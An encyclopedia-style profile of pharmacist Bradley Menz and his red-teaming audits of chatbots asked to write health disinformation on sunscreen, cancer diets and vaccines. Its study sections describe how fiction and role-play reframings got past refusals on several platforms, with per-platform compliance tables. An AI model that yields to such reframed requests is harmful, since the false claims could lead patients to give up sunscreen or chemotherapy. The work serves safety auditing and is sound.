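# Bradley Menz: pharmacist and researcher on AI safeguards against health disinformation

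## From pharmacy and cancer-drug research to the first AI disinformation study

Bradley D. Menz is a pharmacist and Research Fellow at Flinders University in Adelaide, Australia. His best-known studies test whether publicly available AI systems will write false health claims when asked. The first appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2023. In March 2024, *The BMJ* published a larger audit of chatbots and their developers, *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024).

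Before studying AI health disinformation, Menz researched cancer medicines. His earlier papers dealt with the side effects of an immunotherapy drug and with cancer patients' reports of their own health. He and his colleagues now propose monitoring AI through something like the system health authorities use to monitor drugs after approval.

### Training and posts

Menz is a registered pharmacist with an honours degree in pharmacy. His researcher profile at the Australian Research Data Commons lists affiliations with the University of South Australia, Flinders University and the hospital Flinders Medical Centre. In *Bradley Menz* (2024), a Flinders University interview for its research students, he mentioned several small research projects in a hospital and an interest in research that dated back to his degree. He started a PhD mainly to learn study design, AI, machine learning and biostatistics,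 because those skills are useful almost anywhere.

By April 2024 he was in the second year of that PhD, supervised by Ashley Hopkins, Michael Sorich and Andrew Rowland. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the scholarship. Menz had published several papers with his supervisors before enrolling. He said in the same interview that he expected to stay registered as a pharmacist because he enjoys dealing with patients.

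His more recent work concerns AI tools for patient care. Flinders University (2026) featured Menz and Hopkins in a March news story on AI scribes, software that turns a recorded consultation into draft clinical notes. In September, Flinders University's *People affected by cancer need a stronger voice in shaping Generative AI* (2026) introduced him as Dr Menz, a Research Fellow in the College of Medicine and Public Health.

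### Side effects and patients' own reports

Nivolumab, the subject of one early study, is a cancer drug of a type called immune checkpoint inhibitors. It blocks PD-1, a protein that keeps immune cells from attacking a tumor. Blocking PD-1 can also cause the immune system to attack healthy tissue, so the side effects differ from those of chemotherapy. Hospital staff had to learn to recognize these side effects when checkpoint inhibitors were new.

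Menz, Johnson and colleagues (2019) reviewed the case notes of 70 patients who had received nivolumab at two South Australian hospitals. In *The Role of the Pharmacist in Optimizing Cancer Immunotherapy*, they compared the results with the manufacturer's trial data and other published reports. Sixty patients (86%) had at least one adverse event, a harmful or unwanted effect during treatment. Fifty-nine had mild or moderate events and ten (14%) had severe ones, so nine must have had both. The pattern partly matched the trials. The team concluded that pharmacists could help spot the predictable problems, which are fatigue and effects on the gut, hormone system and skin. Seventy patients are too few to reveal rare harms, and case notes include only what staff recorded at the time. Menz was the first of five authors, and neither Hopkins nor Sorich took part.

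Hopkins and Sorich work in clinical pharmacology at Flinders. Much of their cancer research pools individual patient records from several drug trials, which gives them far more patients than any one trial could. Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, including Sorich and Hopkins, pooled three trials in *Association between patient-reported outcomes and survival in HER2-positive advanced breast cancer* (2021) to examine whether patients' own accounts of their health help to predict survival.

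Menz joined a much bigger version of that project. He was fourth of seven authors on *Association between patient-reported outcomes and therapeutic outcomes in patients with breast cancer* (Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues, 2023), which used data from 8,544 patients in eight trials. The patients had filled in a standard questionnaire before treatment. According to the abstract in Menz's ARDC profile, physical functioning, appetite loss and pain were each linked to survival. The team then built a prediction model one item at a time, keeping an item only if it improved the model. Physical functioning was the only item they kept.

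Two years later, Menz led the fuller analysis of the same number of patients. In *Patient‐reported outcome thresholds and their associations with survival*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2025) used cut-off scores to count how many problems each patient had at the start that were serious enough to deserve a clinician's attention. Among the 2,651 patients with advanced cancer, 56% had three or more. Each additional problem was associated with a 5% higher rate of death (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.07). At 24 months, survival was 15% higher among advanced-stage patients with no such problem than among those with three or more. Among the 5,893 patients with early-stage cancer, the number of problems was not associated with survival, but a higher number was associated with slightly more severe side effects.

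These findings are associations, and they come from people who had qualified for drug company trials, more than 90% of whom were White or Asian. The team called for new trials to find out whether treating the reported problems would make any difference. Menz wrote the software and the first draft. He also used machine learning, which he had wanted to study. A model that ranked the problems by how much they weighed on quality of life placed fatigue first.

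### From drug harms to false health claims

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and made large language models (LLMs) familiar to the public. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to typed requests. It can get medical facts wrong by accident and can also write false claims on request. The Flinders group studied this deliberate misuse.

Researchers distinguish health misinformation from health disinformation by intent. Misinformation consists of false health claims that people spread without meaning to mislead, while disinformation consists of false health claims that people make or spread on purpose. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* attributes this intent to the person using an LLM rather than to the LLM itself.

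A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from producing harmful content. Developers can build one into the model during training or add filters to the surrounding product that screen the user's request or the model's answer. It is often hard to tell from the outside which of the two is at work.

Others had warned about AI disinformation before Menz did. In April 2023, *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models* introduced the term "AI-driven infodemic" for a flood of machine-written fake news and scientific articles. The Flinders group added a timed demonstration.

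### The 2023 study

Menz, Modi, Sorich and Hopkins (2024) described the exercise in *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance*, published online in November 2023 and in print in January 2024. They tried to get AI tools to produce misleading blog posts about vaccines and vaping as fast as possible. The posts were meant to address groups such as young parents, pregnant people, older people and people with chronic illnesses, and to include invented testimonials. The vaccine posts were also meant to include references that looked scientific.

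The team tried three text tools. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not produce the requested content, but OpenAI's GPT Playground generated 102 distinct posts, totaling more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes.

The posts also averaged about 167 words. The pharmacist Scott Gavura wrote on the website Science-Based Medicine that the researchers had asked for about 350, so the posts were less than half the requested length. The headline figures are therefore better evidence of the model's speed and variety than of how well it followed instructions.

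Pictures and video took even less time. The team made 20 realistic images in under two minutes. Within five minutes they also had a fake video of a health professional spreading false claims about vaccines, which they could have adapted into more than 40 languages, according to Flinders University's *Medical researchers find AI fails pub test*. The university named the tools as DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and HeyGen, which animates artificial presenters. None of the four researchers had special expertise in getting past safeguards, which suggests that an ordinary person with bad intentions could have done the same.

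The choice of text tool limits what the result shows. The Playground is a web page where developers try out OpenAI's models and adjust their settings. ChatGPT is a separate consumer product and may have safeguards that the Playground lacks. Gavura mistakenly calls the successful tool ChatGPT, but the study did not establish how ChatGPT would have answered the same requests. Bing Chat also ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-4, yet it produced none of the posts. What a user can get from a model therefore depends on the model's version and the product around it, as well as the company behind it.

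Jon Temte, a physician, called it an "interesting small study" in a commentary for the website PracticeUpdate, which seems right. It covered two topics and one text tool that complied, enough to show that AI can produce health disinformation but not how often safeguards fail across the market. The later audit examined that question.

The study also measured only what the tools produced, not how the posts affected readers. Gavura skimmed the posts and thought the volume impressive, but found that "nothing is particularly compelling to a semi-skeptical reader". That is one expert's impression, and a health professional is hardly the intended audience. But the paper's abstract describes the material as convincing, and that claim would need to be tested with ordinary readers.

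### How others responded

Peter Hotez, an American vaccine scientist, wrote the editorial accompanying the paper, and Science-Based Medicine reprinted parts of it. He cited an estimate that vaccination could have prevented more than 200,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between the end of May 2021 and the beginning of September 2022. He noted that these people had been exposed to antivaccine disinformation on cable news and the internet. He argued that if such AI models had been in use earlier, fewer people might have accepted the vaccine at the start and many more might have died.

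Hotez wanted the new White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to make AI-generated disinformation a priority, and he thought health agencies would need help from other parts of government. He also thought the parties needed to cooperate, but doubted they would soon, because Republicans had been trying to curtail research on disinformation. The death toll he gave shows how much harm vaccine refusal can do, but not how much AI would add, since those refusals happened before AI tools were in wide use.

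Another response, the letter *Potential of Large Language Models as Tools Against Medical Disinformation* (Zhu, Mou and Luo, 2024), discussed using LLMs to fight false claims. In a reply of the same title, Hopkins, Menz and Sorich (2024) stressed how well these tools can tailor content to individuals, and held that disinformation produced quickly and cheaply remains a serious problem wherever safeguards are inadequate. The two positions are compatible, because the same model can help a fact-checker or a propagandist, depending largely on its safeguards.

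The paper also won Menz one of eight awards that Flinders gave for the best student research publications of 2023.

### AI vigilance

The group calls its proposal AI vigilance. They modelled it on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval to detect, report and act on harms.

Nivolumab is a good example of why medicine needs such a system. Trials follow a limited number of selected patients for a limited time, so rare harms, and harms in frailer people, may come to light only once many more patients take the drug. If a patient on a checkpoint inhibitor develops colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, *Medicinal mishap*, an article in *Australian Prescriber*, advises the treating staff to report it to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator. One report proves little, but if a pattern emerges across many, the regulator can issue a warning, restrict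 the drug's use or take it off the market. Menz's review of 70 sets of case notes was similar work on a small scale.

*Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* takes three pillars from this system: transparency, surveillance and regulation.

Transparency in medicine includes letting anyone look up a drug's known side effects. The equivalent for an LLM would be a public account of what its safeguards should block and where they have failed.

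Surveillance of a drug continues for as long as people take it. For an LLM, this would mean testing it before and after release and giving health professionals a way to report dangerous output. Hopkins, speaking to Flinders University, asked for "transparent processes to monitor, report, and patch issues in AI tools".

Regulation gives the other two force, because a medicines authority can compel a company to act on what it learns. Menz said in the same release that "governments must enforce regulations to minimise the risk of malicious use".

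The comparison's weak point is intent. Harm from nivolumab is normally unintended, and the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer all want to avoid it. Someone who uses a model to produce disinformation wants the harmful result and has no reason to report it. Readers of the finished post seldom know that a model wrote it, let alone which one. A scheme that relies on reports, as drug regulation largely does, would probably miss most cases. Somebody has to look for the problem by posing as a bad actor, which is in effect what the Flinders team did.

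A person who means to mislead can also respond to a fix by rewording a request or moving to another model, whereas side effects do not adapt, so a warning about colitis stays useful for years.

Opioid painkillers may be a closer parallel than nivolumab, because some people misuse them on purpose and authorities already respond by tracking supply and restricting who can obtain the drugs. That approach depends on controlling a physical product, so it would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download and run.

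The original analogy works much better for misinformation. When a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, nobody wanted that outcome, and the patient or a pharmacist who notices has good reason to report it.

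## The 2024 BMJ audit of chatbots and their developers

The 2023 study found one text tool that would write health disinformation and two that would not. Menz and colleagues began a broader test in September 2023 and published it in *The BMJ* in March 2024. They examined which popular chatbots would write false claims about cancer, whether this changed over three months, and how the companies responded to reports of a problem. The team had grown from four authors to fourteen, including three consumer advisers who had helped with the study from its conception. Developers have since replaced every model tested, so the figures describe only the products of 2023.

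### The design

The team tested four models through five products, all on default settings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 through both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, formerly called Bing Chat. They used Google's PaLM 2 through Bard, Meta's Llama 2 through HuggingChat, and Anthropic's Claude 2 through Poe, a service that offers models from several companies.

The two false claims were that sunscreen causes skin cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. The team chose them because they come up often online and could do serious harm. A person who believed them might stop using sunscreen or give up chemotherapy.

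In the first round, the team used direct prompts, openly asking for the false content. They requested scientific-looking blog posts of at least 300 words, with invented testimonials, each written for one of four audiences: young adults, parents, older people or people recently diagnosed with cancer. Because chatbots' answers vary, the team submitted each request five times. With four audiences and two claims, this made 40 direct prompts for each combination.

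If a tool refused, the team gave it 80 indirect prompts, which sought the same content under a different framing. Half presented the post as fiction, and half gave the model a role to play. Tools that had already complied received no indirect prompts in September.

### What the chatbots wrote in September 2023

| Model and platform | Posts from 40 direct prompts | Time taken | Posts from 80 indirect prompts |
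|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 through ChatGPT | 40 | 38 minutes | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 through Bard | 37 | 23 minutes | Not tested |
| Llama 2 through HuggingChat | 36 | 51 minutes | Not tested |
| GPT-4 through Copilot | 0 | – | 0 |
| Claude 2 through Poe | 0 | – | 0 |

The three tools that complied wrote 113 posts in response to 120 requests. Bard refused three requests and Llama 2 refused four, but these refusals would hardly delay a user, who could submit the request again. The posts totaled more than 40,000 words, or about 350 each, so these models met the length requirement much better than the GPT Playground had in the earlier study. Two of Llama 2's posts were identical, and several others shared titles or passages.

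Seven refusals out of 120 is just under 6%, but the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of 5%, or 7 of 150. The extra 30 requests presumably come from the December retest, when the team submitted five prompts on each of the two claims to each of the three tools. By then, ChatGPT was refusing direct prompts and complied only with indirect ones. All seven refusals in the count date from September, so the 5% figure must exclude ChatGPT's later refusals and, though fair for September, is a poor summary of the December results.

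ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts, and Bard to three of its 37. The disclaimers described the content as fictional or advised readers to check it with a doctor. They came after the references, where anyone could easily find and delete them, and the team still counted the posts as disinformation. That seems right for a study of deliberate misuse, but it complicates comparisons with the group's November 2025 retest, which did not count posts with clear disclaimers.

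As in the 2023 study, the team did not measure whether anyone would believe or share the posts. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review that discusses both of Menz's studies, cites an experiment that measured belief. The 697 participants rated false tweets written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as true more often than false tweets written by people. This makes the worry about persuasion plausible, though tweets are very different from 350-word articles with made-up references.

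The format of a false claim also affects how credible people find it. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people two true and two false health texts, presented to each person as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. People could generally tell true from false, but they found the false texts more credible as chatbot conversations or forum posts than as articles. The posts in the BMJ study were articles. The sample was mostly young and female, and there were only two false texts, but the result suggests that a chatbot giving false answers directly to patients could do more damage than the same chatbot writing blog posts for someone else to publish.

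### The retest after 12 weeks

In December 2023, the team ran a smaller test on the same platforms. They gave each tool ten direct prompts on the two cancer claims, all requesting posts aimed at young adults, and used indirect prompts if it refused. Google had since moved Bard from PaLM 2 to a newer model, Gemini Pro.

Copilot had changed the most. In September it had refused all 120 prompts, direct and indirect, but now it wrote posts on both claims in response to direct prompts. ChatGPT had become stricter and now required indirect prompts. Bard and HuggingChat still complied with direct prompts, and Claude 2 still refused all prompts.

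According to Flinders University's press release, *Many AI tools lack safeguards to prevent mass health disinformation*, the retest suggested that safeguards had not improved. That is true of Bard and HuggingChat, but ChatGPT had become somewhat harder to misuse, although reframing a request was enough to get past its refusals.

To broaden the test beyond two claims about cancer, the team added three more in December: that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19 and that genetically modified foods are part of a secret plan to reduce the world's population. In February 2024 it added the claim that sugar causes cancer, which it treated as less clear-cut than the rest. ChatGPT and Copilot produced posts on all six topics, sometimes only after indirect prompts, and Claude 2 produced none. Llama 2 refused only the vaccine claim. Gemini Pro refused the claims about vaccines,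 hydroxychloroquine and sugar.

BMJ Group's press release, *Effective processes for reporting and responding to safeguard vulnerabilities are also lacking*, took the extra topics as a sign that the results were consistent across a broad range of themes. That overstates the consistency, because Gemini Pro refused three of the six. One possible explanation is that developers guarded most closely against the falsehoods that had drawn the most publicity during the pandemic. This would fit with Bard's refusal to write vaccine posts in the 2023 study, but the companies had published nothing that could confirm it.

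Results like these also depend on how the tester words a request, and the authors accepted that Claude 2 might have given way to other prompts. Its 130 refusals on the cancer claims therefore don't prove that it would never write a false post. The failures are less uncertain, because a single false post shows that a tool can write one.

### Locating the safeguards

The team could compare the products but could not look inside them to see whether a refusal came from the model or the platform.

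In September, GPT-4 wrote every requested post through ChatGPT and none through Copilot. Since the underlying model was the same, the authors thought Copilot likely had safeguards of its own, though Microsoft could have been running a differently adjusted version of GPT-4.

Claude 2's refusals could have come from the model or from Poe. The team therefore tried Claude 2 through Anthropic's own website, where it also refused, and then Llama 2 through Poe, where it complied. A general filter on Poe should have stopped Llama 2 as well, so the team attributed the refusals to Claude 2 itself. These checks point to Anthropic, but they do not exclude a separate screening system that Anthropic might have applied to all of Claude 2's traffic.

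A safeguard built into a model also covers other companies' products that use the model, but one built into a single platform protects against misuse only there, and an update to that platform can remove it. The authors believed something like this had happened to Copilot but could not tell whether Microsoft had intended the change. They suggested that lawmakers consider standards for third-party filters, which might narrow the gap between products built on the same model.

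### What the companies disclosed

In the second half of the study, the team searched the developers' websites for four things: a way for users to report harmful output, a public register of reported problems and fixes, a tool for detecting text written by the company's model, and a public statement of what the safeguards were supposed to prevent. Every company had a reporting channel, but the team found none of the other three on any company's website.

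The team then used the reporting channels to tell the developers which prompts it had submitted and how the chatbots had responded. It asked them to confirm receipt and to answer its questions about registers, detection tools and safeguards. Developers who did not answer got a second message after seven days, and the team stopped counting replies after four weeks.

Anthropic, whose Claude 2 had produced no disinformation, and Poe confirmed receipt. They also confirmed that they had no public log of problems, no detection tool and no public guidelines on intended safeguards. The developers of ChatGPT, Bard and HuggingChat, the three tools that had produced disinformation in September, did not confirm receipt. The paper's results do not mention a reply from Microsoft, whose Copilot had refused every request at that point.

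A company can act on a report without replying to it. OpenAI may have done so, and ChatGPT was stricter by December. But outsiders could not tell whether the report had led to the change, and a public register would have let them. The researchers also acknowledged that they might have missed something on the websites, which the companies could have corrected by replying.

The missing statements of intended safeguards may be the more serious gap. Without them, the authors could not tell whether OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had tried to block health disinformation and failed, or had never made it a priority. A regulator would need to know whether the companies have safeguards to repair or still have to decide to build them.

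### The case for regulation and auditing

In the Flinders press release, Menz said "we need to act now" to protect people from AI-generated health disinformation, which often looks realistic and could be very dangerous to anyone who followed it. He wanted public health and medical bodies to give a clear, united message about preventing it. Hopkins, a senior author, said governments needed to ensure that current and planned AI rules were adequate, and mentioned the debates then under way in the United States and the European Union.

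Menz and his colleagues called for stronger regulation, more transparency and routine auditing, much as they had in their earlier proposal for AI vigilance. They also argued that the companies could afford to do better. OpenAI was worth about $29 billion at the time and Microsoft $2.8 trillion. Claude 2's refusals had also shown that a useful public chatbot could turn down these requests.

Copilot's results are the best argument for routine auditing. Anyone who tested it only in September would have given it full marks, but that verdict would have been wrong by December. In *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information*, a companion article in the same journal, Sorich, Menz and Hopkins (2024) likewise called for frequent, ongoing audits because companies release and update models so often.

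They also proposed different remedies for accidental errors and for disinformation. A chatbot that looks up reliable sources and says when it is unsure should make fewer mistakes, but these measures do little against a user who wants a false answer. For disinformation, they recommended safeguards in or around the model, and digital watermarks, which are hidden marks that would help social media sites and search engines identify AI-written material and remove it if necessary.

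Few authorities could have enforced any of this in March 2024. The EU had only just approved its AI Act, The Independent reported in *AI chatbots ‘lack safeguards to prevent spread of health disinformation’*. At a summit in Britain the year before, leading AI companies had agreed to let government safety institutes test new models before release, but no legislation backed the agreement, and it was unclear whether the institutes could stop a release. An official auditor might therefore have documented a problem, as the Flinders team did, without anyone being obliged to fix it.

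Kacper Gradon of Warsaw University of Technology supported stricter rules in the accompanying editorial, *Generative artificial intelligence and medical disinformation*. According to BMJ Group's summary, he argued that developers should be held accountable for underestimating how malicious users might exploit their products. He wanted lawyers, ethicists, public health experts, developers and patients to quickly develop enforceable safety standards together, so that AI would be "secure by design". He also drew attention to the use of fiction and role play to get around safeguards. In September, though, those techniques had failed every time, and the tools that wrote disinformation had done so without them. Gradon later co-authored *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* with the group.

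Stricter safeguards could make models less useful for some beneficial purposes, as Menz and his colleagues briefly acknowledged in the BMJ paper. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request about sunscreen and cancer cannot help a nurse write a leaflet debunking the myth that sunscreen causes cancer. The team said that Claude 2 had remained useful, but they did not test it with harmless health requests. There is some reason to doubt their claim, because Claude 2 responded to their indirect prompts by saying that it could not take on fictional roles or characters. They counted this as an extra layer of protection, but a novelist with an innocent request might have received the same answer.

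Later research suggests that models can avoid producing harmful content without refusing many harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.03). On one set of prompts, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones, compared with 41% and 12% for Airavata.

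Frequent refusals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be safe. The prompts mostly concerned hate speech and other sensitive subjects rather than false medical claims, and comparing models cannot show what happens when a developer tightens one model's safeguards. To find that out for health, auditors would have to submit ordinary medical questions as well as requests for disinformation, and report the results of both.

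## Whether safeguards improved by late 2025

In late November 2025, two years after the BMJ tests, the Flinders group and its partners tested newer chatbots with the same false claims. Natansh Modi, a pharmacist at the University of South Australia who had worked on both earlier studies, led the project. Menz was fourth of thirteen authors. The group reported the results in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, a research letter that *JMIR Infodemiology* published in April 2026. Two of the six platforms produced no disinformation, while each of the other four produced it in response to at least 60% of the prompts.

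### The design

Five of the platforms were successors to those from 2023: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini (formerly Bard), Claude and Meta AI. The sixth, Grok, comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. The team used the ordinary public version of each, on default settings, from 27 to 30 November 2025.

Each platform received 90 prompts covering the six claims from the BMJ paper, which were about sunscreen, alkaline diets, vaccines, hydroxychloroquine, genetically modified foods and sugar. Thirty prompts were direct and 60 were indirect, with half of the indirect prompts using role play and half using fiction. One researcher, Cyril Alex, entered all 540 prompts, each in a new conversation so that earlier exchanges could not affect the answer.

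Alex and Modi then coded every answer independently. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction, refutation or clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate. They never disagreed, which suggests that most answers were clear-cut, but Alex had entered the prompts and so knew which platform had produced each answer. Users can delete disclaimers, so the counts may understate how much disinformation someone with bad intentions could obtain.

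### Results by type of prompt

The table shows how many answers the team counted as disinformation.

| Platform and model | 30 direct prompts | 30 role-play prompts | 30 fiction prompts | All 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
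| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Gemini refused every direct prompt, as Claude and ChatGPT did, but it complied with 58 of the 60 indirect prompts, more than any other platform. Its total was close to Copilot's. The authors concluded that Gemini's safeguard responded mainly to a request's phrasing and much less to its content. Such a safeguard would stop only people who give up after one refusal. A test that used only direct prompts would have missed this weakness, and the authors added that developers and independent testers still commonly use a single type of prompt.

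Grok's results show that direct prompts can be a harder test than indirect ones. Grok wrote disinformation for 19 of 30 direct prompts (63%), slightly above its 58% rate for all indirect prompts together. It did so for only 10 of 30 role-play prompts, so an audit that relied on role play would have made Grok look safer than it was.

The authors credited the perfect scores to safeguards at the platform level, but this test could not separate the effect of the platform from that of the model. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI models and had opposite results, but ChatGPT used GPT-5.1 and Copilot used GPT-5, so the difference could come from the platforms or the models.

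### What zero failures can show

A chatbot that produces nothing false in 30 attempts may still produce falsehoods occasionally. Suppose it complies with a fraction *p* of all requests for health disinformation, and that each test prompt is an independent random draw from those requests. The chance that it refuses *n* prompts in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest compliance rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* straight refusals. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

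For Gemini's 30 direct prompts, the limit is 3/30, or 10%. A chatbot that complied with a tenth of requests would have about a 4% chance of refusing 30 in a row (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). For the 90 prompts that ChatGPT and Claude each refused, the limit is 3/90, or about 3%. At that rate, a user would get one false post for roughly every 30 requests, which would hinder mass production but wouldn't stop someone who needs a single article.

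Some researchers report such limits with their results. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how often models refuse prompts about biological research, gives a 95% interval of 0 to 2.1% for a model that refused none of 180 prompts. The upper limit is a little above 3/180, or 1.7%, because the study uses a slightly different formula.

The Flinders prompts were not independent random draws, however, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 30 direct prompts covered six claims, with five prompts per claim, and a model that refuses one request about vaccines and autism will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, where a model responds the same way to every prompt on a claim, the 30 prompts amount to only six observations, and the limit rises from 10% to about 39%. The true limit is presumably between these two figures.

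The researchers also chose the claims, several of which are well-known falsehoods that developers have had years to guard against. A perfect score on these is weak evidence of how a model would handle a newer or more obscure rumor, or a wording that nobody tested. In *RefusalBench*, Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of the 180 prompts under three framings and 87% under a fourth.

None of this casts doubt on the gap between platforms. They all took the same test, and chance could not plausibly explain why two scored 0 and the rest scored 54 or more.

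### The comparison with 2023

The authors concluded that the safeguards of ChatGPT and Gemini appeared to have improved since 2023, that Claude's had remained strong and that Copilot's had declined. The evidence of change is good for ChatGPT, mixed for Gemini and poor for Copilot.

In September 2023, ChatGPT wrote every post the team requested. By December 2023 it refused direct prompts but still complied with indirect ones, so its resistance to all 60 indirect prompts in 2025 is the more important change. It is uncertain how much ChatGPT improved after September 2023, because the 2025 rule on disclaimers would have excluded some of the September 2023 posts.

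The finding that Gemini improved is based only on direct prompts. In the winter of 2023–24, Menz and colleagues found that Google's chatbot refused the claims about vaccines, hydroxychloroquine and sugar even when prompted indirectly. In 2025 it refused only two of 60 indirect prompts across all six claims. That is too few to account for every prompt on any one claim, so it must have written disinformation on those three topics as well. On this evidence, Google's protection against indirect requests on these topics had weakened.

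The letter's baseline for Copilot was September 2023, when Copilot refused everything. By December, however, it was complying with direct prompts, and the letter's introduction lists it among the tools that frequently produced disinformation in 2023. Measured from December, writing disinformation for 14 of 30 direct prompts in late 2025 could even be a modest improvement. The December test was too small to settle this, and the BMJ paper reported which claims Copilot would write about, not how often it did so. On this record, Copilot's safeguards failed in late 2023 and were still failing at least part of the time two years later.

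Changes in the test make all these comparisons less certain. In September 2023 each platform received 40 direct prompts about two cancer claims, whereas in 2025 it received 30 spread over six claims. If a model refuses prompts about vaccine myths more often than prompts about diet myths, adding vaccine prompts will lower its failure rate even if its safeguards stay the same. The published table combines the six claims, so readers cannot use it to compare the cancer claims alone.

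In 2023 the team had used Claude through Poe and Llama through HuggingChat, but in 2025 it used Anthropic's and Meta's own platforms. Llama's failure rate on direct prompts fell from 90% to 47%. The team did not call this an improvement, which was wise because the model, the platform and the mix of claims had all changed.

### An independent test of DeepSeek and GPT models

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), a team led from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, reached a bleaker result in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. They mainly studied how well AI models diagnose patients and analyze medical records, with a particular interest in DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models that hospitals can run on their own computers. More than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025.

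They also tested safeguards, adapting the method of the BMJ study. They chose 14 misleading claims, one for each medical specialty in their sample of 50 patient records. For each record, they asked each model to write a statement supporting the claim for that specialty, so each model was given each claim three to five times. The seven models, two from DeepSeek and five from OpenAI accessed through ChatGPT or Copilot, had 350 writing tasks in total. The models complied with 126 (36%) on the first, direct request and another 174 (50%) after indirect prompts. They refused every attempt in the remaining 50 (14%). DeepSeek-V3 eventually complied on all 50 of its tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on 49. The most resistant model, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot, complied on 35.

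The overall failure rate of 86% is not comparable with the percentages in Modi's study. Yang and colleagues made up to four attempts at each task, trying again only after a refusal, and counted the safeguards as having failed if any attempt succeeded. Scored this way, a model with a 50% chance of complying each time would fail on 94% of tasks. Modi's team scored every prompt separately. The first round in Beijing is the closest equivalent to the direct prompts in Modi's study, and its failure rate was 36%, compared with 26% across the six platforms in November 2025. If Modi's team had counted a whole claim as a failure after a single false answer, Gemini would have failed on all six claims.

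The requests also differed, because the Beijing team asked for a realistic and scientifically accurate statement with two genuine references, while the Flinders prompts of 2023 had openly allowed invented ones. Some of the 14 claims had no clear right answer, such as the claim that coffee is bad for the heart. A model that argues for a disputed view when asked for accuracy has arguably done nothing wrong. Other claims were plainly false, such as the claim that smoking is good for health, but the headline figures combine the two kinds. The references were a clearer failure. Of the 600 that the team checked, 56% did not exist, although the prompts had told the models to verify them.

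Blinded physicians judged the answers, an advantage over the Flinders design. But the tests ran in February and March 2025, so the models were older than those in Modi's study, even though the paper came out seven months later. The tests did not include Claude or Gemini.

One finding from Beijing, that GPT models resisted misuse better in Copilot than in ChatGPT, was the opposite of Modi's. Copilot had also been safer in September 2023, but ChatGPT was safer that December and again in November 2025. The methods varied too much for an exact comparison, but someone who chose between the two products based on a single test would have had roughly even odds of picking the one that later did worse.

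### Other languages, ordinary users and newer models

Modi's study used only English prompts, and its authors warned that chatbots give less accurate health answers in other languages. Safeguards may vary in the same way. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write articles based on 440 false claims, some of them about health, in eight languages. Both models complied less often in English than in most of the other languages. Llama complied with at least 97% of requests in Nepali, and GPT-4o often complied with all of them in Urdu. Igbo was an exception, with GPT-4o complying less than in other languages. English-only results therefore probably overstate how well safeguards work in much of the world.

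People can also get promotional falsehoods from AI models without meaning to deceive anyone. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in 1,272 conversations with simulated users, some of whom held mistaken beliefs about cancer treatment. Unsafe responses rose from 5.1% to 14.4% when the user promoted an unproven treatment or doubted a proven one. The script ended with a request for promotional blog content, and such content featured in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.8% to 36.8%. All these rates are approximate because an AI model did the scoring, and its overall verdict matched the human one in only 73% of pilot conversations.

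That study is also relevant to the decision to enter each Flinders prompt in a new conversation. When Kouzy and colleagues asked their questions separately, 14.7% of the responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% when they asked the same questions in one continuous conversation. Chatbots might therefore do somewhat better against a user who builds up to a false claim gradually, although other research on deliberate attacks has found the opposite.

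People can also reach these models outside consumer platforms. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) found that developer-level settings could make most of the models they tested give false health answers.

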